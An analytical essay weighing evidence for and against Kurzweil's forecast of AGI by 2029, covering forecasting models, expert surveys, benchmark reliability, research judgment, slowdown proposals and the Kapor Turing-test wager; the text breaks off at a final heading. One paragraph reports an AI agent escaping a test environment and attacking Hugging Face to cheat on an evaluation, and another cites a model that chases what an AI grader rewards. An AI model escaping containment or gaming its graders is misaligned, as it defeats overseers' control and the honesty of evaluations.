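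The February date deserves the least confidence. The full model simulates many possible histories of AI under different assumptions, and the forecasters kept only those that matched METR's estimate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The filtered forecast therefore comes from unusual runs of a model that had just failed a test. If the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May, the forecast dates are later. The group admits that its model was wrong, and it looked for the reason but found no firm answer.

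Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on November 19 that experts outside the AI Futures Project thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. They thought AI could speed up research and perhaps create a runaway loop. The article appeared two weeks after METR's report, so these opinions may not be independent support for that report.

The AI Futures Project has previously moved its forecasts both later and earlier. FutureSearch, a company that helped write the original timeline forecast, recalls that during 2025 Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms the best engineers slipped to 2029, and Eli Lifland's to roughly 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight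 further change. Forecasts that move by a year or more after a few months of data can easily reverse.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted, and later raised this estimate to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, which is still close to Kurzweil's deadline for AGI, a less demanding milestone.

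Most other forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to take "six months" in a company's promise to mean six to 18 months. These results remove one common reason for dismissing the 2027 forecasts, that AI forecasts always predict progress too early, but they don't show that the 2027 forecasts are right.

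### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a better test of whether AI can do original research than benchmarks, whose answers someone already knows. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they addressed more than 370 outstanding problems, including some of the most famous unproven conjectures. Some mathematicians questioned the point of continuing to work, while others saw plenty left for people to do.

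These results are strong evidence that AI can find ideas that generations of experts missed, but weaker evidence that it can run an AI laboratory. A mathematician's program can test a proposed step immediately and at almost no cost, while testing a new training idea at full scale may take weeks and cost millions of dollars. Choosing which ideas to fund is a different skill from proving theorems. On the other hand, a laboratory can use a training method that works before anyone understands it, whereas Kahn reports that mathematicians expect to need months or even years to make sense of OpenAI's proofs.

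### Claims that the singularity has begun

Some executives go further than the forecasters. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk said much the same in January. Kahn also cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. He also cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who placed humanity in its "foothills". Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors that they had been working on this assumption since January 1.

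The Collisons at least offered figures, reporting that the number of companies incorporating through Stripe had more than doubled since January and that new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year. Kahn connects this to people who use AI agents to run a business alone, citing an analysis of census data in which the number of one-person firms rose 20% while the number of larger new firms stayed roughly flat. This economic change has little to do with whether machines are about to surpass human intelligence.

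Altman spoke days after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group replied to Altman in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He granted that escaping from human control would be part of a singularity, but said the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. This agent was pursuing a task people had given it, and OpenAI could still shut it down.

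Much of this dispute is about what "singularity" means. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularized the term in 1993, meant that machines of greater than human intelligence would drive progress beyond what people could predict. Clark appeals to Vinge but emphasizes science moving too fast for people to keep up. Mathematics may already meet that standard. Jackson's test of independent goals is stricter in one respect, but a very capable and obedient AI would never pass it, however much it changed the world. Altman wrote in 2025 of a "gentle" singularity that people would experience as a series of ordinary improvements.

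### Whether Kurzweil's dates fit together

Kurzweil still puts the singularity in 2045. He expects steady exponential growth to lead to it and rejects the idea of a sudden explosion after AGI. An exponential curve has no break in it, so Quiroz-Gutierrez's description of Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break is closer to Vinge's idea.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil accepted that machines able to redesign themselves would eventually improve very rapidly, and disagreed only about the timing. He argued that a machine that passes the Turing test matches an ordinary educated person, and that a hundred people picked at random from a shopping mall would have trouble building even a simple computer, let alone designing a better brain. A hundred scientists and engineers could make progress, but he thought machines would need years after 2029 to match them in every relevant skill.

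This was a reasonable argument for a long gap when Kurzweil made it. He has since raised his standard for AGI to expertise in thousands of fields, and a machine that met it would have the engineers' skills from the start. He kept both dates when he changed the definition, so his original explanation for the 16 years between them no longer works.

His chart of computing power gives the date some support. He now estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and a millionfold increase would bring this to 10²⁰. If price-performance keeps doubling every 18 months, $1,000 will buy that much computing power in about 2050, and $10,000 will buy it in about 2045, even without an intelligence explosion.

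The difficulty is whether growth would stay steady once AI did the research. In the equations of his 2005 appendix, knowledge W grows at a rate proportional to computing power V, which is itself proportional to W. That describes people using better and better tools. If computers also replace the people, the research workforce grows with V too, and the rate becomes proportional to V², and so to W². Let b stand for how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates:

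dW/dt = kW^(2−b)

When b is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential, as Kurzweil expects. When b is less than 1, growth is faster than exponential and each doubling takes less time than the last, until shortages of chips or electricity interfere. When b is greater than 1, growth is slower than exponential. Exponential growth after full automation would therefore be something of a coincidence. Nobody has measured b well, and a year of accelerated progress at one company is too little data to estimate it.

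Kurzweil could still be right that the singularity, as he defines it, will come in 2045, because it requires people to merge with AI. Connecting billions of brains to computers takes devices, factories and medical trials, and this work could easily last into the 2040s even if software research were fully automated by 2028. But in that case, if b is below 1, AI would be far beyond human ability for most of that time. Kurzweil imagines people and machines becoming more intelligent together, but people would be joining very late.

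## The case that AGI will come later than 2029

The forecasts for 2027 rest mainly on how fast AI is improving at well-specified tasks. Many sceptics accept that this progress is real but doubt it will produce AGI within three years. Some of their arguments, if correct, imply that AGI will come after 2029. Others only make the date less certain, which counts against Kurzweil's word "certainly" but leaves 2029 possible.

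### Expert surveys

The newest expert survey comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel answered its eighth set of questions between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that its median date for AGI was 2050. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a person would cost.

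The best-known earlier survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace's team had asked a smaller group much the same questions in 2022.

| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
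| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation, with no human workers | 2116 |
| LEAP, 2026, as Lee reports it | 90% of non-physical tasks, better than top experts | 2050 |

The median answer to the same question moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it 69 years later, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Answers this sensitive to wording are weak evidence for any particular year. LEAP's 2050 doesn't show that experts have become more cautious since 2023, because both the people and the question were different.

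The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results and before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Todd found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated recent progress, so the next round may well bring earlier dates. Still, 21 years would be a large error. The survey shows that many informed people consider AGI by 2029 unlikely, although Kurzweil says everybody accepts it.

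Sceptics also often cite an older figure, which Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a view about current approaches rather than timing, so someone could share it and still expect a new approach to work by 2028. The researcher in Voss's headline is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2034 date was from January 2026. By November, his group was forecasting that AI capable of replacing human AI researchers would arrive in 2027.

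### A missing ingredient

Yann LeCun is the most prominent scientist who thinks today's methods cannot reach AGI. He won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and later left Meta to start AMI Labs, which builds what he calls world models. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end.

Language models work by predicting the next word. In a Seoul talk summarised in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun granted that this works very well for programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable. He argued that most information about the physical world is much less predictable, so an AI that acts in the world needs to learn physical regularities and causes so that it can predict what an action will do before taking it.

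LeCun doesn't think that predicting video frame by frame would solve this, because no program can predict how every leaf on a tree will move. He made this argument at the ECCV computer vision conference, and 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reports it at length. His alternative, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), turns a scene into an abstract description and then predicts the next description. The description can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as how the leaves move.

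In late November LeCun repeated his claim that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). He has long supported this with a rough calculation. A large language model learns from about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has taken in about as much data through vision alone.

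The calculation shows how much information text leaves out, but not how much of that information intelligence requires. People who are blind from birth receive none of the visual data and are as intelligent as anyone else. The leading models also now learn from images as well as text, so LeCun's argument about text, even if entirely correct, has little bearing on them.

The best reply to him is that language models have started to do some of what he says they can't. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar games in the ARC-AGI-3 test, it wrote down the rules as it discovered them, in a shorthand it invented, and used them to plan its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result a compact symbolic world model. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

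Models have also become good at questions about space. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people and models about positions and distances in a scene after a movement. On comparisons, such as which object is closer, people were right 87.2% of the time and Astra 94.2%. On questions that involve a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another, people scored 71.3% and Astra 85.6%. People did worst when the movement had changed the correct answer. The comparison is rough because the people and models answered different subsets of the questions, but the models had no special equipment for handling three dimensions.

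These examples involve games and pictures, and a robot in a kitchen faces a harder problem. LeCun may still be right about robots, but his argument has become much less convincing for mental work in the past year. It supports a date after 2029 only if AGI has to handle the physical world too, or if language models stall soon for the reason he gives.

### Reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he accepted that Astra builds them and called this extraordinarily vindicating. His new objection was that nobody knows how robust the ability is, which he called "THE key question." He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

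Two months later, Google researchers tested one kind of robustness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. The researchers took their categories from AI failures that people had posted on social media, then wrote new questions for them. They kept a question only if it was simple, needed no expertise, and would look absurd to get wrong. They also required that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 get it wrong at least once in four tries.

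The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

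Much of the drop is simple arithmetic. If errors fall at random, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. Reliability matters for AGI for the same reason. At 97% per step, a model would finish a hundred-step job without an error about 5% of the time. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who once led Tesla's work on self-driving, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. In his experience, each further "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before.

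One reply is that the exam consists of questions that some model had already failed, so it overstates how often models fail in ordinary use. A question also counted as easy if most people could answer it, which is a much looser standard than getting every variant right every time. In long jobs, a model can check its work and correct mistakes, as people do, so one bad step need not ruin the result. Reliability is also rising with ability. Among the models that Kelly and colleagues feature, the consistent score ranges from 18.6% to 92.4%.

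Some apparent failures also come from flaws in the tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and bad grading. GPT-5.6 Sol answered more than 90% of the corrected questions correctly at least once in four tries. But the paper notes that the average over four tries is a better guide to reliability, which is the sceptics' concern.

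Poor results on real work are harder to blame on a badly made test. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, gives one possible reason. He writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand what the user wanted, and pursues whatever an AI grader would reward.

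So reliability is an obstacle that AI had not overcome by the end of 2026. Whether overcoming it takes until 2030 depends on how long each further nine of reliability takes, which nobody has measured for general work. Marcus himself made only a modest forecast in Dubai in December. Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* quotes him as saying that today's systems lack reliability and deep understanding and that AGI will not arrive in 2027. If he is right, the AI Futures Project's forecasts are probably too early, but Kurzweil's could still come true in 2028 or 2029.

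### Research judgment

The case for 2027 assumes that AI will soon do all the work of an AI researcher, including deciding what to work on. No computer can check such a decision when it is made. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tried to measure the ability to make such decisions, using proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that researchers reported making with strong confidence, and then only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would pick the same higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

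Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. The models had improved greatly at mathematics and programming, but apparently not on this test.

With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of about ten points either way, so neither the original result nor the rerun can rank the models. The researchers also agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and reached 77% only after discussion and heavy filtering. One commenter on the *TASTE* post worked out that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used very little reasoning and had no web search. Fable 5 also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The gap between people and models is probably real, but it could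 be much smaller than 17 points.

Models' efficiency at designing experiments has improved much faster than their final results in one recent study. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed problem in AI research and had them design experiments, while a separate program wrote the code. The study used eight tasks and 24 human experts, and compared each model with the best expert attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' result with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. By that measure, the best models' advantage has doubled every three months since December 2025. Measured by final results, it has doubled only every 14.6 months, and that pace has not increased.

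AI also did well when benchmarks defined success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the agents' results.

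AI does less well when it has to choose the research question. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists went on to publish in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This second test is flawed because a model would lose points for having better ideas than the scientists.

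Weak judgment in AI would slow the research loop but not stop it. People can keep choosing the directions while AI does everything else, and a company that can run a hundred experiments cheaply needs less skill at choosing among them. The studies therefore count mainly against full automation in 2027. They would count against AGI by 2029 only if AI's judgment stayed near its present level for three more years, and the data cover too few pairs and too few months to tell whether it will.

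### Physical work and learning on the job

LeCun said in Seoul that "any teenager" can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, and no robot can do a new task without training. He concludes that understanding language turned out to be easy for machines, but understanding the real world did not.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, made a more specific argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Companies hope to teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people at work. Brooks objects that human dexterity depends heavily on touch, which videos don't record, and that nobody has collected touch data on a scale close to that of the text that made language models possible. If he is right, faster chips and better algorithms will not help much until someone gathers the data,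 which will take time because it has to be recorded from real hands.

I. J. Good's loop does not obviously get around this, because software can improve itself at the speed of computers, while a robot has to wait for physical events, such as a cup falling. This is the sceptics' best argument for a date well after 2029, but it applies only to definitions of AGI that include physical skill, and most don't. LEAP's covers only non-physical tasks, and Elon Musk's latest forecast also leaves out physical work. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him predicting that by the end of 2027 AI will do "anything digital" at a superhuman level. In April 2024 Musk had expected AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, so he is one of those whose date has moved later. Kurzweil's thousands of fields, however, would presumably include some, such as surgery, in which expertise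 is partly manual.

AI agents have trouble learning on the job, even in office work. A new employee is much more useful after six months than in the first week, having learned who does what and which mistakes to avoid. In his 2025 interview, Karpathy said that agents lacked this ability, among other things, and that a user could not simply tell an agent something and expect it to remember. A model's training ends before its release, and it normally learns nothing lasting from the people who use it.

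Developers have found partial substitutes. An agent can keep notes and read them later, and GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on the games in ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning as well as its notes. That suggests some of the deficit is an engineering problem. But the games are short, and no one has shown that notes can replace months of experience in a job. This leaves the date uncertain by a few years in either direction.

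In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy. They expect the spread to take decades, because organisations have to redesign their work and will not hand over risky decisions to systems they don't trust. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, which supports their view. But they could be right about the economy and Kurzweil could still be right about the date, because he predicted that AGI would exist by 2029, not that it would have changed most workplaces by then.

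### Slowdowns

AGI could also come later than 2029 if AI companies or their governments choose to go more slowly than they are able to. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. DW11 (2026) noted in *DW11's Shortform* that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's co-founders, but no chief executives.

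Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. The government could block training it judged too risky. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

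He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its security and its control over how the model behaves. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, as does work at other companies. The AI Futures Project modeled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible if researchers keep finding better algorithms while they wait, so that the model they eventually train is better than the one they would have trained in December.

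The proposed law would matter more. Suppose, for illustration, that four much stronger models come between today's AI and AGI. A wait of 60 to 90 days after each would add eight to twelve months in total. That would move a forecast of late 2027 to the second half of 2028, still within Kurzweil's deadline, but push a forecast of mid-2029 into 2030. In practice the delay would be shorter, because companies would use the waits for other research.

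Congress would first have to pass the law. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the leading companies write rules to suit themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). An American law would also not bind developers in China. Some who doubt that AGI is near see no reason to slow down. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried about extinction at all.

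A shortage of money could delay AGI more than any of these measures. Marcus told his Dubai audience that AI companies have unsustainable valuations, and compared the business to airlines, where competition keeps profit margins very low. He also said, according to Anadolu Ajansı, that about 90% of companies investing in AI have seen no return. If investors came to agree with him in 2027, training budgets would stop growing fourfold a year, and AGI could easily slip past 2029 even if every technical problem were solvable. This is a weak forecast because it requires predicting both a financial crash and its timing. But Kurzweil's deadline is only three years away, so even a temporary loss of funding could make him wrong.

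## What would count as AGI by 2029

People who give different dates for AGI often define it differently. The forecasting site Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, runs two questions on the subject. In June 2026, the median date was June 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and February 2033 for the first "general" one. To count as general, a system must, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. Kurzweil's deadline falls between the two dates, so whether the Metaculus forecasts support him depends on which definition is used.

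### Kurzweil's changing standard

Kurzweil used the Turing test as the standard in his 2005 book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes him as expecting computers to pass it by the end of the 2020s, and he took passing as a sign of intelligence indistinguishable from a human's. In a 2024 radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he said he had predicted that by 2029 computers would both pass the Turing test and reach AGI, "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do."

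A year later, his definition of AGI was more demanding. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he said that AGI will do what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time, and that AI was "not quite there yet". (The automatic transcript gives his date as 2020, plainly an error for 2029.) His newest definition, which refers to thousands of fields, comes from Peter Diamandis's podcast Moonshots in January 2026, as TeamDay reports.

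Kurzweil has raised his standard without moving the date, whereas someone protecting a forecast would be expected to do the opposite. But the new standard is harder to check than a Turing test, which has a procedure and a result. Kurzweil has not listed the thousands of fields, set a pass mark or named an examiner.

He sometimes uses a looser standard, which is whether people are convinced. He told Diamandis that by 2029 "everyone will accept it". In the TWiT interview he said he had always expected about five years of disagreement over whether machines were passing the Turing test, and that those years had begun. Taken literally, the forecast that everyone will accept it is riskier than one about what machines can do, because some philosophers will deny that any computer is intelligent, whatever it can do.

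### The wager with Kapor

Only one version of the forecast has written rules. In 2002 Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor made the first bet run by the Long Now Foundation, a charity that encourages long-term thinking. Kapor bet that no machine would have passed the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

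*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the procedure. Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person they agree on form a committee, which appoints three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know. Each judge spends two hours exchanging text messages with each of the three contestants and one computer, for a total of 24 hours across all judges. The contestants and the computer all try to seem human and may invent life stories. No judge or contestant may use a computer to boost their own intelligence. Read literally, this rule stops judges from using an AI to help identify the computer.

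Each judge then decides whether each contestant is a person or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

Kurzweil wins if a computer does this before the end of 2029.

The ranking is the harder condition. If the computer imitated people perfectly, each judge would rank the four at random and call the lowest one the machine. The computer would then avoid being last with at least two judges 84% of the time. But it would meet the ranking condition only 56% of the time, because it would have to do as well as most of the people, who would be just as convincing.

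This matters because the rules require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. A perfect imitator would pass at least one of three trials 92% of the time, at least two 59% of the time, and all three only 18% of the time. The committee, which includes both men or their deputies, would have to decide how many passes are required.

Kapor argued that a judge can ask about anything in human life, and that a computer will lack the understanding of subtle experiences and emotions that people get from living in a body. Kurzweil replied that researchers would reverse-engineer the brain and use what they learned to write programs that think as people do. Researchers built language models without reverse-engineering the brain, so Kurzweil could win the bet for a reason he did not give.

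Kurzweil and Kapor have both insisted on a serious test. In 2014, contest organizers announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil tried the program and posted a transcript to show how poor it was. When the Long Now Foundation asked whether the result settled their bet, Kapor answered, "Not at all".

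Forecasters have favored Kurzweil, though by how much is unclear. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), they gave him an 85% chance in both September and late October 2025. In November, the play-money betting site Manifold showed 52% and 55% for two versions of the same question, listed as related questions under *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

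The 85% also looks high beside another Metaculus forecast. In October 2025, the median date for an AI passing a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds of success by the end of that year. All these forecasts are more than a year old and predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

### What the Turing test experiments found

Language models can already pass a much shorter test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges messaged a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then had to pick the person. The 284 participants, some students and the rest paid volunteers recruited online, played 1,023 games. If judges can't tell the two apart, they should pick the AI as the person half the time.

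Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Both models were told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When the models were told only to convince the judge that they were human, the rates were 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled 23% of judges, which suggests that some judges were guessing or had odd ideas about how an AI talks.

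Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had because the conversations were longer or because the model was different. LLaMa did equally well at both lengths.

*Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five-minute limit people often associate with Turing's test comes from his prediction about machines around the year 2000. His criterion was whether judges would be wrong as often with a machine as they were when a man was pretending to be a woman.

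In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tried a longer test in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it was trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. The judges got 17 final answers right and 16 wrong, and three were undecided. Many judges took slang and missing commas as signs of a person, but these clues misled them more often than they helped.

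Those games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each. The researchers also told the AI to match the length of the other person's answers. With just 36 final verdicts, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to tell people from machines.

People did better in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which showed them group discussions written by people and by AI. They identified the human discussion 61% of the time. But they were reading finished conversations, so they couldn't ask questions, and the AI discussions came from older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

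| | Jones and Bergen | Segersven and Henttonen | Kapor wager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 or 15 minutes, shared between two contestants | 30 to 100 minutes, about five questions | Two hours with each contestant |
| Contestants | One person, one AI | One person, one AI | Three people, one AI |
| Judges | Students and paid online volunteers | Volunteers from a university's list | Three people chosen by the committee |
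| AI's instructions | A persona written by researchers | A prompt written by the AI itself | Left to the committee and whoever supplies the AI |
| To pass | Judges do no better than chance | Judges do no better than chance | Two of three judges call it human, and it ranks level with or above two of three people |

Conversations in the 15-minute games had a median of 22 messages. At that rate, a two-hour interview would have 176, giving a judge time to return to an earlier story and look for contradictions. Kurzweil said in 2025 that AI still had trouble keeping a consistent personality.

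The judges might also be better than Jones and Bergen's, who mostly made small talk. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for making a chatbot ignore its instructions, and Kapor would presumably want judges who know those tricks. But judges who knew more about language models did no better than the rest, and longer games or more messages didn't clearly help.

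The evidence so far goes against Kapor's own argument, with one exception. Questions about human experience were among the least useful to judges, probably because models learn from a lot of text about falling in love or feeling the wind. The exception is an earlier test among rock climbers, cited by Segersven and Henttonen, in which the AI knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. A two-hour interview with a specialist could reveal more such gaps.

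An AI could probably pass much of the wager's test today, but 15-minute chats with untrained judges are weak evidence that it would win. Winning would also prove less than Kurzweil once thought. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen describes the test as "measuring humanlikeness". Judges often identified the humans by what they did not know. An AI with expert knowledge of thousands of fields would have to hide nearly all of it, as Kurzweil accepts, so an AGI could fail by showing too much of what it knows. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people accept that language models have passed the test but still deny that they are intelligent.

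### Three other definitions

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, addresses the vagueness of "AGI" by replacing a single threshold with a scale. It ranks AI by how it compares with skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one the top 10%, and a "Virtuoso" the top 1%. The highest level is superhuman. The paper put ChatGPT at the Emerging level.

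Two people can agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, if one means Competent on this scale and the other means Expert. Kurzweil's standard was nearer to Competent in 2005 and is now close to Expert, or higher.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this with tests adapted from a standard theory of human mental abilities. The tests cover ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

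The scores behind GPT-5's total are very uneven. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 points out of 10 for vision and none for storing long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new from one session to the next. Such a system could still score 90%, because the ten abilities have equal weight. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to a simple average, because it lets strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero.

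The system's ability profile is more informative than either overall score, because zero is too low for such a useful system and 57% is too high if most jobs depend on the missing ability.

OpenAI has long used an economic definition. Its charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Employers, who have money at stake, will eventually find out whether AI meets this definition, which is an advantage. But "most" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most wages. If the work includes nursing and construction, AI without good robots cannot qualify. The definition also requires AI to do better than people, while Hendrycks only requires it to match them.

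### The argument that AGI is already here

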